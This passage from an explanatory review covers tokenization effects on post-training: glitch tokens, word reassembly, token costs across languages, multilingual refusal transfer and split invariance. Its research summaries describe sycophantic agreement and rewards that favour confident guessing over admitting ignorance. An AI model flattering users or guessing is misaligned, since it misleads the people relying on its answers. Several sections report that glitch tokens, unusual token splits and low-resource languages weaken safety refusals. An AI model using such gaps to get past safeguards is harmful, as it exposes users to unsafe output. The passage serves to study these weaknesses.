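Gradient descent can repair most glitch tokens once someone has listed them. GlitchCleaner, one of the methods that Tang and colleagues compare with their own, trains a small set of extra weights that becomes active when a listed token appears, and it fixed 70.73 percent of glitch tokens on average. Another, GlitchEdit, mixes each bad embedding with those of normal neighbours and fixed 58.39 percent. None of the compared methods uses preference pairs, but there is no obvious reason why pairs couldn't work, since a pair whose preferred response correctly repeats " davidjl"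 gives a gradient to that token's rows in both the input and output embedding tables. A program could write such pairs for every entry in the vocabulary.

Reinforcement learning would be harder to start, because the model almost never samples a severely under-trained token. The model could produce the same string from other tokens, but only if it had learned the spelling. Otherwise, it would first need training on supervised examples or preference pairs.

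Glitch tokens can also interfere with behaviour that post-training did teach. Tang and colleagues put them into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 percent. With substitutions for the glitch tokens, the rate fell to 6.1 percent. The models had evidently learned to refuse most of these requests, and the glitch tokens interfered. It is unclear how much of the remaining 6.1 percent is related to tokens, because there is no rate for the same requests without glitch tokens.

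A developer who relies on such substitutions has to rebuild the list after every round of fine-tuning, because a split that works for one set of parameters may not work for the next. Building the list took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight GPUs for the ten models.

### How a model reassembles a split word

Most rare names have no token of their own, so the tokenizer splits them into pieces that the model has to combine. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) traces how this happens, mainly in Llama 2 7B. In the second and third layers, the last token of a split word draws heavily on the pieces before it through attention, which moves information between positions. The network's feed-forward parts, which transform each position separately, then add a representation of the whole word at that last position, and later layers largely ignore the earlier pieces.

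To test whether the model had combined a word's tokens into one representation, the researchers inserted the hidden state at the word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. If the model wrote the original word, that single vector must have identified it. This worked from at least one layer for 77.4 percent of words that the tokenizer naturally splits. Success rates were higher for Llama 3 and Yi.

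The failures probably include many rare words. In a related experiment, a simple classifier used hidden states to distinguish real words split into multiple tokens from shuffled tokens, with up to 89 percent accuracy. The real words it misclassified were often rare and complex, such as "Unitarianism". It also misclassified some invented words that resembled real ones, such as "quadruropic".

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied why models reassemble some split words better than others. They took words that have their own token, split them artificially and compared the resulting hidden state with that of the intact word. Llama 2 reassembles "poor" well from po + or, with a similarity of 0.91, but "error" badly from err + or, with 0.48. When they copied one second-layer attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the model moved towards "poor".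 Across thousands of such pairs, this replacement closed 53 percent of the gap between a failed and a successful word.

Some token splits can make a model mistake where a word begins. Llama 2 predicted sensible continuations such as "technology" when "advanced" was split as ad + vanced. When the split was advance + d, it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the final "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

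The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. Words split into more pieces took only a few more layers to complete. In Llama 2, which has 32 layers, two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, counting from zero. A model is therefore unlikely to fail on a familiar word just because it is split into many pieces. However, the method can't test real rare names, because it needs a single token for the whole word as a comparison, and those names have none.

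### Separating splitting from rarity

Splitting and rarity nearly always occur together, as with the Malayalam surname, but splitting a familiar name can separate them. Kaplan and colleagues asked a model for the capitals of countries whose names are single tokens, and it got 95 percent right. When they split each country's name in two, it got 88 percent right. The facts were equally well known in both cases, so the split caused the 7-point drop. This may overstate the harm of an ordinary split, because artificial splits are unfamiliar to the model.

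The same experiment shows how much accuracy on the split names depends on reassembly. When the researchers removed the few feed-forward updates that carried the country's name, accuracy fell to 41 percent. Removing the same number of updates at random left it at 74 percent.

Lesci and colleagues avoided artificial splits by comparing strings at the vocabulary cut-off, and they also found that splitting hurts. But they measured the probability the model assigns to the characters, and a model can assign a low probability to a name and still answer many questions about the person correctly.

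GlitchPatch improves answers by splitting tokens, which is compatible with both results. A single token helps when it appeared often in training, and the cut-off study describes the average string near the boundary. GlitchPatch instead targets tokens that the model handles badly and searches for a split that the model handles well.

An experiment with invented people could measure how name splitting and rarity each affect factual recall. Researchers would write short biographies, give half the people single-token names and the other half names that the tokenizer splits, and vary the number of training documents about each person from one to a hundred. Differences between the two groups at the same number of documents would come from the split, and differences within each group would come from rarity. The single-token names would have to be free of earlier associations, which is difficult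 because a string usually gets its own token by being common.

When a tokenizer splits a rare name into common tokens, correcting that name can also affect others. Suppose it cuts both Kowalski and the rarer Kowalewicz after "Kowal", and a model keeps calling a Ms Kowalewicz "Kowalski". A preference pair that corrects this makes "ewicz" more likely and "ski" less likely after "Kowal" in that text. The tokens are common, so the update reaches them, but it may also make the model less likely to write "Kowalski" for people who really have that name. The strawberry example had the same problem with digits. An under-trained token isn't shared with other names in this way, so correcting it doesn't affect them, and correcting them doesn't improve it.

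### Learning to admit ignorance

For a person who rarely appears in the model's training data, the best available answer may be "I don't know." Preference training can reward that answer directly, using pairs in which the preferred response says the name is unfamiliar and the rejected one invents a biography. These pairs contain no facts about the person, so they can't teach the model any. A pair with the true biography can teach those facts, but only about that person, while training the model to decline could carry over to every unfamiliar name.

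Whether training encourages the habit depends on how it scores a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c*. If the model would be right with probability *p*, answering is worthwhile only when

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a plain pass-or-fail reward, the penalty for a wrong answer, *c*, is 0, so a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right still scores better on average than declining. With *c* at 1, the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with *c* at 3, only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. Human raters who can't check a biography can also encourage guessing, since they may well prefer three confident paragraphs to an admission of ignorance.

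The model also needs some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar. One candidate is the difference in hidden states between recognized words and meaningless combinations of tokens, which Kaplan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect. Preference training could teach the model to decline based on that difference, without changing how it reads the name. But judging by the classifier's mistakes, the model might decline to discuss a real person because it failed to assemble the name from its tokens, or talk confidently about an invented person whose name resembles a familiar one.

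Neither the reassembly studies nor the work on glitch tokens measured how often models decline to answer. An easy way to test whether tokenization affects this rate would be to ask about well-known people with their names split in unusual ways. If a trained model then answered "I don't know" more often about people it can otherwise describe, its answers would depend partly on the tokens and not only on the limits of its knowledge.

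## Languages that tokenizers split into more pieces

Common English words are usually single tokens, so a name split into many pieces is an exception. In Malayalam, the tokenizer splits ordinary words too. *The Tokenizer Tax*, a September 2026 study by CLEAR, a research alliance on language fairness in AI, cites a sentence that takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic, one of the main languages of Ethiopia.

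Models also give harmful or wrong answers more often in many languages that tokenizers split heavily, even after safety training. These languages usually have the least training text, so the tokenizer may not be the cause.

### How large the differences are

Ahia and colleagues found in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) that speakers of many languages pay more for commercial models and get poorer results. Petrov and colleagues documented similar gaps the same year. The tokenizer that OpenAI then used for ChatGPT and GPT-4 needed about 1.6 times as many tokens for a text in Italian as for the same text in English, 2.6 times as many in Bulgarian and 3 times as many in Arabic.

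IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the CLEAR study, gives more recent figures. Among the 20 most common languages online, the highest token count was 1.5 to 5 times the lowest. Across 200 languages, the ratio reached 17 in one model.

Larger vocabularies have helped some languages a great deal. *TokLens* (2026) calculates that GPT-2's tokenizer uses 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, while the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 tokenizers use less than 4 times as many. These ratios depend on what counts as a word, since Japanese doesn't put spaces between words. Comparing token counts for translations of the same sentence avoids this problem.

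Silfverström (2026), in *The Nordic token tax*, compared token counts for 3,000 sentences across twelve of the newest models, from nine developers. Swedish took between 32 and 68 percent more tokens than English, and Finnish up to twice as many. The article illustrates the gap with "meeting", which is one token for GPT-6.1, and the Swedish "mötet", which is two. However, "mötet" means "the meeting", which is also two tokens in English, though the sentence totals don't depend on this example.

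Scarce data explains part of the disparity, because BPE merges whatever is frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer. But *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* describes about 7,000 tokenizers, each built for one of 97 languages, and token counts for equivalent text still varied widely when the amount of data, its content and the vocabulary size were the same.

The writing system also affects how many pieces a tokenizer produces. Computers store an unaccented Latin letter as one byte but a Malayalam or Amharic letter as three, so a tokenizer that starts from bytes needs two merges to build one Malayalam or Amharic letter. Asturian, a language of northern Spain, uses the Latin alphabet. According to IT之家, this and its resemblance to Italian and other Romance languages are why it does relatively well even though it is missing from Common Crawl, a huge collection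 of web pages.

### What longer sequences do to training

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so less text fits when a language needs more tokens per sentence. Processing the same text also takes more computation. *The Token Tax* (2025) says that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the computation needed for training. This is true of attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, but the computation in the other layers only doubles.

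The model also makes more predictions per sentence, although some are trivial. For example, every Amharic letter starts with the same byte. If the tokenizer leaves that byte as a separate token, the model can predict it almost perfectly regardless of what the text means.

In preference training, the token count changes how strongly the loss pushes on each sentence. For example, CLEAR's sentence could be the preferred response, with β at 0.1 and the rejected response's probability unchanged. If training has raised the log-probability of each token in the sentence by 0.5, the DPO score has risen by 0.1 × 0.5 × 13 = 0.65 in English and by 0.1 × 0.5 × 78 = 3.9 in Amharic.

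| | English | Malayalam | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the sentence | 13 | 26 | 78 |
| Such sentences that fit in 1,024 tokens | 78 | 39 | 13 |
| Rise in the DPO score | 0.65 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Factor *c* scaling the next DPO update | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Weight of each token if the loss averages | 0.077 | 0.038 | 0.013 |

All three pairs start with *c* at 0.5. Because DPO sums over tokens, the Amharic sentence usually gets the largest total push at first. But by the time each of its tokens has gained 0.5, the push has nearly stopped, while the English pair's *c* is still about two thirds of its initial value. If the difference between a good and a bad answer depends on one or two tokens, such as the piece that means "not", the Amharic pair can satisfy the loss through small changes to all the other tokens. A loss that averages over tokens instead gives the decisive Amharic token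 only a sixth of the weight it would have in English.

Refusals could be especially sensitive to this. Qi and colleagues found that safety training in English mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. "I cannot" takes only two tokens in English, but a similar opening would take about twelve in a language that the tokenizer splits into six times as many. The first token might be only the byte that every letter shares, so a refusal and a harmful answer would start with the same token. These predictions follow from the loss, but no published experiment appears to have tested them by comparing languages.

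### Preference training in English, tests in other languages

Preference pairs in English might be enough even if pairs in Amharic train a model poorly. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs in which the preferred continuation was not toxic. They had the models continue provocative prompts in 17 languages, sampling 25 continuations per prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8 to 3.9 percent for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2 to 20.1 percent for Llama 3 8B. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers updated less than 2 percent of those models' parameters.

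The study traced the effect of English training on other languages to shared neurons in mGPT. Of the 196,608 neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, 36 actively contributed to toxic text, and these promoted related words in several languages at once. Reducing their activity directly lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO on English pairs also made these neurons less active in every language.

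Transfer was weakest for Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. It was stronger where the model represented a sentence and its English translation similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. This suggests that scarce data weakens transfer, although Li and colleagues did not compare token counts. They also limited every continuation to 20 tokens, so continuations in more heavily split languages contain less text that could be toxic. In CLEAR, 20 tokens cover about one and a half sentences in English but only a quarter of a sentence in Amharic, though Amharic wasn't among the 17 languages. The limit makes toxicity rates harder to compare across languages, but it doesn't undermine comparisons before and after training within a language.

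All 17 languages had fairly plentiful data, and avoiding toxicity may transfer between languages more easily than other behaviour does. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which mostly English preference training made models worse at answering questions in other languages, and several studies in which refusal training transferred poorly.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested refusals under more controlled conditions. The researchers started with versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused harmful requests, and trained them with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer was always a refusal. The full dataset has 2,889 pairs in each of 12 European languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which the researchers classify as low-resource.

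| Version | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's original instruction-tuned model | 18.5 | 4.4 |
| Refusals removed | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| Then trained on English pairs | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| Then trained on pairs in six high-resource languages | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Then trained on pairs in all twelve languages | 6.0 | 0.8 |

Training on English pairs alone removed most of the harmful answers in both models, but the researchers conclude that English isn't enough. The larger model's results support this conclusion. After English-only training, it still gave harmful answers to 19.8 percent of Slovenian requests, compared with 1.5 percent after training on all twelve languages. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the full dataset has twelve times as many pairs.

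For the smaller model, English-only training seems to have worked better than training on all twelve languages, but the model then often replied in the wrong language. The share of answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40 percent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A model can reach a low rate of harmful answers by learning one English refusal and using it for every language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the safest model in the study, came close to this. It gave at most 2 percent harmful answers in any language and nearly always refused with the same English sentence, which does little to help a Latvian speaker understand why the model won't answer.

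Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with the same number of pairs for each. English pairs lowered the harmful rate in Latvian to 6.2 percent. Latvian pairs lowered it only to 8.1 percent and left the English rate at 35.0 percent. Transfer also tended to work well between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

How well refusals transfer also depends on the model and the test. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B, after safety training in high-resource languages only, had a harmful rate of 1.16 percent on AdvBench-x, a multilingual set of harmful requests. With the same approach, Qwen3 8B had a rate of 5.88 percent on AdvBench-x and 23.39 percent on another test, MultiJail.

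### Weaker results in low-resource languages

The European languages in these experiments have far more text online than many others. *All Languages Matter* (2023) had already found that four widely used models gave more unsafe answers in every other language tested than in English. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) studied languages with much less text, including Hausa, Igbo and Kamba. Its main measure was the share of on-topic responses that were harmful. For GPT-4, now an old model, this share was at most 2 percent in nine high-resource languages but 25 to 38 percent in the low-resource ones.

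They tested whether more safety training would help by training Llama 2 7B on an English preference dataset machine-translated into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. They also tested Meta's chat version of the model. Each cell gives the harmful rate, then the share of responses that were on topic, both in percent.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
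|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 / 33.0 | 80.4 / 24.8 |
| SFT on all ten languages | 57.4 / 37.8 | 70.6 / 28.2 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 / 33.8 | 78.0 / 23.6 |
| Meta's chat model | 35.6 / 90.8 | 57.0 / 36.8 |

The base model was about equally harmful in both groups, and every kind of training helped the high-resource languages more. But most responses in the low-resource languages were off topic, and the harmful rate excludes those. For Meta's chat model, multiplying the average harmful rate by the average on-topic rate suggests that roughly 32 percent of all responses were harmful in high-resource languages and 21 percent in low-resource ones. The low-resource languages look safer by this measure only because the model's responses were so often off topic. GPT-4's gap doesn't disappear this way, since about three quarters of its low-resource responses were on topic.

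Reinforcement learning left the model more harmful than SFT alone did, and Shen and colleagues looked for the reason in the reward model. The reward model picked the better answer 63.3 percent of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4 percent in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing. Fragmentation, scarce pretraining text, and the translations could each cause this. If a small translation program blurs the difference between two answers in Kamba, even a fluent reader can't tell which is better.

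Reward models can transfer across languages on some tasks. Li and colleagues mention a study in which reward models trained on English successfully guided training for summarization in other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, reports that MPO, a method that works on the reward gap between safe and unsafe answers across languages, consistently beat standard DPO. The review also warns about copying refusals from a stronger model. In one study, copying them without filtering raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 points because of the stronger model's ambiguous refusals.

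A model's "refusal direction" is the average difference between its hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compares these directions across languages including English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Directions from languages in which the model already refuses fairly well also affected refusals in other languages, while those from languages in which it refuses badly had no reliable effect in any language. This resembles the one-sided transfer between English and Latvian.

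### Fragmentation or scarce data

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, make the most direct case that tokenization contributes to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. They tested six models in 38 languages, comparing the average log-probability per token of a fixed agreeing answer to each prompt with that of a fixed disagreeing or refusing one. All six models favoured agreement more often in languages nearly absent from instruction data than in high-resource languages, by 11.1 to 36.4 percentage points. The researchers call fragmentation, the splitting of words into more tokens, a structural driver of this failure.

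Shah and colleagues' evidence is a correlation, and the measure of fragmentation is flawed. It counts tokens per string between spaces, but Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five languages in the worst group, don't normally put spaces between words. A "word" in this measure can therefore be a whole phrase, which inflates fragmentation in some of the languages where the models did worst. Two models, Gemma 3 and the Indian model Sarvam-M, showed almost no gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. Shah and colleagues credit Sarvam-M's result to both its tokenizer and its training data, so that result doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

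Studies of general knowledge have the same limitation. In *The Token Tax*, fragmentation explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in accuracy across African languages, depending on the model and subject. Reasoning models scored 8 to 12 points higher in these languages than other models, which suggests that many of the errors can be corrected without a new tokenizer. *TokLens* also finds that measures of tokenizer quality predict scores in different languages, but cautions that pretraining data may account for part of the relationship.

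Comparisons that keep the tokenizer fixed are more informative. After Meta's own training, the 8B version of Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 34.6 percent of Latvian requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues took a version whose refusals other developers had removed and retrained it on English pairs, after which it gave harmful answers to 6.2 percent. Both models use the same tokenizer, so the way it splits Latvian can't have made the higher rate unavoidable. However, the test requests resembled the training data, and a model trained only on refusals may also refuse more harmless requests.

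An older comparison supports the same conclusion. *All Languages Matter* found that Llama 2's chat model was less safe than Vicuna in English but safer in other languages. Vicuna is based on the first Llama, which has the same tokenizer as Llama 2, so the difference must come from training. The paper attributes it to Llama 2 being the stronger base model.

To test the effect of pretraining more directly, Shen and colleagues repeated their SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate fell from 70.6 to 68.2 percent in low-resource languages and from 57.4 to 55.0 percent in high-resource ones, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. More multilingual text seems to have helped a little in both groups, but this result doesn't show that a lack of low-resource text caused the gap. The extra text may also have included very little in the five languages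 tested.

These comparisons show that training can greatly reduce safety gaps without changing the tokenizer, at least in languages like Latvian. They don't show that fragmentation is harmless, because none of them varies it. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen base models with different tokenizers, but those models have had no safety training. One study in 27 languages also changed the tokens but not the language, by splitting the same text in different ways.

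Languages like Asturian could also help, because they have little training data but their text splits into relatively few tokens. If safety training carried over to Asturian much better than to an equally rare language in a heavily split script, fragmentation would be a plausible reason. Another would be that Asturian shares many words with Spanish and Italian, which are common in training data.

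## Whether trained behaviour survives a different split of the same text

Ideally, a model would respond to a text in the same way however a tokenizer happened to split it. This property is called tokenization invariance. Ghosh and Jyothi, in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define it with a function *f* that takes a token sequence and returns whatever one wants to compare, such as a hidden state, a set of next-token probabilities or an answer. The model is invariant if

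$$f(s_1) \approx f(s_2) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \text{decode}(s_1) = \text{decode}(s_2).$$

With the toy vocabulary, an invariant model would treat all nine ways of splitting "lowest" alike. It could still make errors, for example because it had never learned how a word is spelled, but re-splitting the prompt would never correct them.

Fine-tuning nearly always uses canonically tokenized prompts, so the loss does not directly require the trained behaviour to carry over to other splits of the same text. The behaviour often carries over anyway, at least in English.

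### Random splits in English

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and reading. They split the prompts either randomly into smaller tokens or into single characters. The table shows the average percentage of its normal score that each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
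| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

The models that scored higher on normally tokenized prompts also kept a larger share of their scores when the prompts were split differently. All three did better on questions that called for a short written answer than on multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the models write in canonical tokens even when the prompt is split oddly, so they soon have some normally tokenized text to work from.

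These averages make the weakest model look more robust than it is, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, which has four options per question, OLMo's score fell from 59.5 to 30.4 percent when the text was split into single characters. It kept about half its score, but guessing would give 25 percent. Its margin above guessing fell from 34.5 points to 5.4, or 16 percent of the original margin.

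### What supervised fine-tuning corrects

To find out where the robustness comes from, Zheng and colleagues gave prompts split into single characters to OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 models from successive stages of training. The base models mostly produced nonsense, and at most 32 percent of the words in their output were among the 10,000 most common English words. When someone who likes having guests asked for a recipe, one base model produced phrases such as "that you enjoy haviin gauests at your hoome", which evidently drew on part of the request.

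Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any preference training. Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Llama base model several times, changing one part of the procedure each time. With normal SFT, 79 percent of the words in its replies were on the list of common words. The model also performed well when the loss included the user's instruction, and when plain "Question" and "Answer" labels replaced the chat format.

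Two other changes removed the benefit. The share of common words fell to 7 percent when the instruction and reply ran together without labels, and was 18 percent when the researchers cut ordinary replies in two and presented the first part as the user's message. The model seems to need examples in which one party asks and another answers, with a marker between them.

Two further tests suggest why. Llama 3.1 8B could repeat an oddly split word correctly about as often before post-training (90.8 percent) as after it (92.0 percent). But when it had to pick the misspelled word from a pair, where the other word was spelled correctly but split oddly, the base model was right 48.2 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both versions apparently treat an odd split as a spelling mistake. A base model continues text in the style it is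 given, so it adds more mistakes, whereas SFT teaches the model to reply fluently whatever the user's message looks like.

This is the best evidence that post-training can correct an effect of tokenization, and it happened without anyone putting odd splits in the training data. But the correction is narrow, and it concerns splits that users rarely send. SFT stopped the models from seeing mistakes in oddly split text and imitating them, but did little for their ability to recognize the words, which was already good. The instruction-tuned Llama model still did far better at arithmetic when its digits were regrouped, so SFT had not stopped the split from affecting its performance.

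SFT also doesn't always make a model less sensitive to small changes. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) split one token at a time and measured how the probability of a fixed continuation changed. In the base version of OLMo 2 7B, the median split made the continuation about 10 percent less likely, and 39 percent of splits made it more likely. A few splits had large effects. For example, splitting "river" into riv + er in "The river had carved a deep canyon over" made the expected continuation about 56 times less likely.

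Wolf and colleagues repeated the measurement at later stages of training in three model families. The splits that mattered most changed mainly between the base model and SFT, and largely stayed the same after that. The size of the effects stayed the same in OLMo 2, grew in Olmo 3 and shrank in Tülu 3. In Tülu 3, the share of splits that made the continuation more likely had risen from 27 to 47 percent by the DPO stage, so preference training may contribute. Jain and colleagues' finding that OLMo 2 continued to improve on re-split programming problems during DPO also suggests this, although the model improved on normal prompts too.

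### Larger losses in other languages

English is a favourable case because models are trained on so much of it. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages on six tasks, including school mathematics and reading comprehension. The table shows the average drop in score as a percentage of the normal score.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8 | 41.0 |
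| Qwen3 8B | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9 | 20.9 |

The same Llama model lost only about 12 percent on random splits in the English tests, though those tests used different benchmarks and a different method of random splitting. Losses were larger in languages that the tokenizer normally splits into more tokens per word. As with safety, scarce training data could also explain this, and Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they did not separate the two possible causes.

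The researchers ruled out extra length as the only reason re-split prompts are harder. The same text can be split in different ways into the same number of tokens, such as T + hing and Th + ing. When they used only splits within 5 percent of the canonical length, most of the loss remained, so unfamiliar token boundaries must cause much of it.

The effect also appears in the models' hidden states. Ghosh and Jyothi took the hidden state at the end of a sentence and looked for the most similar one among sentences in another language. In all three models, this found the right translation more often with canonical tokens than with random splits or single characters. Splitting into single characters reduced accuracy relatively little for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, perhaps because their tokens are already short, and most for Thai.

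Random splits lowered the scores of larger models somewhat less. On reading comprehension, the drop was 14.6 percent for Qwen3 4B, 12.0 percent for the 8B model and 10.8 percent for the 14B model. On mathematics, it was 21.1 percent for the 4B model and 16.2 percent for the 14B model. Their normal mathematics scores were almost the same, so greater size seems to help with unusual splits even when it doesn't help with the task.

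The main results leave out Malayalam and eight other languages, most of them from South Asia. Qwen's tokenizer already splits these almost into single characters, so few other splits are possible. A model could seem almost perfectly invariant in Malayalam just for this reason, and still do badly because of the split it normally receives. Invariance is therefore a poor measure of how much the tokenizer harms performance in the languages it splits most finely.

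### Training on varied splits

If models are sensitive to splits they have never seen, an obvious remedy is to train them on more splits. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English science questions and tested it on similar questions in every language. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. One version of the training data repeated each question 30 times in canonical tokens. Another contained 30 copies of each question with different splits, chosen to range from the canonical number of tokens to three times that number, plus some in single characters.

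| Training | Canonical, % correct | Random splits, % correct | Relative loss, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 71.8 | 8.5 |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2 | 73.7 | 9.4 |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8 | 74.8 | 8.6 |

Training on varied splits raised accuracy on random splits by 3 points, and the improvement carried over from English to other languages. But the model mainly became better at answering science questions, as repeating the questions in canonical tokens alone raised accuracy by 1.9 points. The gap between accuracy on normal and random splits grew from 6.5 points before training to 7.0 afterwards. It widened more with plain repetition, so varied splits had a modest benefit.

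Steger and colleagues had much more success on a narrower task when they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on LangGame, the multiple-choice questions about letters in words. After training on canonical tokens, the model answered 94.0 percent correctly, but random splits lowered its accuracy by 29.8 points. After training on questions that StochasTok had split at random, it answered 94.8 percent correctly, and random splits lowered its accuracy by only 0.5 points.

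How the training splits are chosen matters when there are few of them. StochasTok can't produce every split, because it divides one token into two at each step. If the vocabulary contains "revolution", "re", "vol" and "ution", but neither "revol" nor "volution", StochasTok can't split "revolution" into re + vol + ution. It also favours some of the splits it can produce over others. Steger and colleagues wrote a sampler that makes every split with a chosen number of pieces equally likely. At the lowest training setting, it reduced the loss to 4.8 points, compared with 11.7 for StochasTok.

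Several differences between the two studies could explain their different results. Steger and colleagues used about 10,000 training questions with ten splits each, and tested the model on the same kind of question in the same language. LangGame is also about letters, so learning which letters a token contains helps with the task. Steger and colleagues showed that a small model can become almost invariant to the split for a task it was trained on. They tested only question answering, so it is unknown whether this extends to writing free text.

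Seeing varied splits in the prompt can help a model a little, even without further training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model read ten solved LangGame questions before answering a new one that had been split at random. It got 70.3 percent right when the examples were in canonical tokens and 81.8 percent when StochasTok had split them. On six general benchmarks, the same change added only 0.5 to 2.7 points.

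None of these experiments used preference pairs. In principle, a developer could apply DPO to prompts split in different ways, leaving both responses unchanged. This would train the model to prefer the better response however the prompt was split.

### Unusual tokens in a model's own output

Few users can choose how their prompts are split, since most services accept only text. But models sometimes produce non-canonical splits themselves, and then continue from them. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens. The table gives the percentage of outputs with at least one non-canonical split.

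| Task | Language of the output | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | English | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Rephrasing | Turkish | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Mathematics | English | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| Mathematics | German | 22.3 | 29.4 |
| Translation from English | German | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Translation from English | Turkish | 27.6 | 44.4 |

Commercial models also split the same text in different ways. The services that ran them didn't always reveal the tokens, but they did report how many they billed for. GPT-5 mini produced the same text twice with different token counts for at least 7 percent of the Turkish and Swahili prompts. In the German tests, the most expensive split of a text cost up to 15 percent more than the cheapest.

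These rates count whole outputs, so they can't be compared directly with Dong and Qin's finding that re-encoding changed at most 0.08 percent of tokens. If each token independently had a 0.08 percent chance of being non-canonical, about a third of 500-token outputs would contain at least one. Chatzi and colleagues also prove that with BPE, a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever tokens are added, so the chance that an output is non-canonical never falls as the output gets longer.

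Unusual splits tend to cluster. In long German translations by GPT-4o mini, once the model had split a word non-canonically, it split every later occurrence the same way 88 percent of the time. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda with some preliminary experiments, reports that each non-canonical token multiplied the odds of the next word being non-canonical by 1.9 to 3.2. In one model, the effect was still visible thirty to sixty words later. Models also wrote more non-canonical tokens after reading them in the prompt, though according to the agenda, random disturbances to the prompt can have a similar effect. A reader who ran separate tests commented that such tokens made up 0 to 5 percent of output, depending on the context, and became rarer as models got larger.

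One way to prevent this is canonical generation. At each step, it sets the probability of any token that would make the sequence non-canonical to zero and scales up the others. This has a small drawback. In the toy vocabulary, the model may still choose "es" after "low", because low + es is the canonical split of "lowes". But it can't then add "t", because the canonical split of "lowest" is low + est, so it has to write some other, less likely word.

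Chatzi and colleagues compared normal and canonical generation on outputs that had become non-canonical, restarting each from the first non-canonical token. On German mathematics problems, Llama got 37 percent right with either method, and Qwen got 63 percent right with normal generation and 62 percent with canonical generation. Translations were slightly worse with canonical generation. If the non-canonical tokens had been doing much harm, removing them should have improved the results. At these rates, the models seem able to process their own non-canonical splits well enough.

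Other evidence suggests that different splits of the same text still contain somewhat different information. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* found useful signal in non-canonical splits, even though they hold very little of a text's probability. Combining a model's probabilities across several splits can improve its benchmark results. A model that treated all splits of a text identically would gain little from this.

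### Consistency training

Researchers have also found that models refuse harmful requests less reliably when the text is split in unusual ways. Wolf and colleagues tested consistency training as a remedy. It uses two copies of the same model. A frozen reference copy reads the canonical prompt, while the copy in training reads the same prompt with a different split and learns to behave as the reference does. In one version, the reference first writes a reply *y*, and the loss for a split *s_i* is

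$$D(s_c, s_i) = \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_c, y_{<j}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_i, y_{<j})\big),$$

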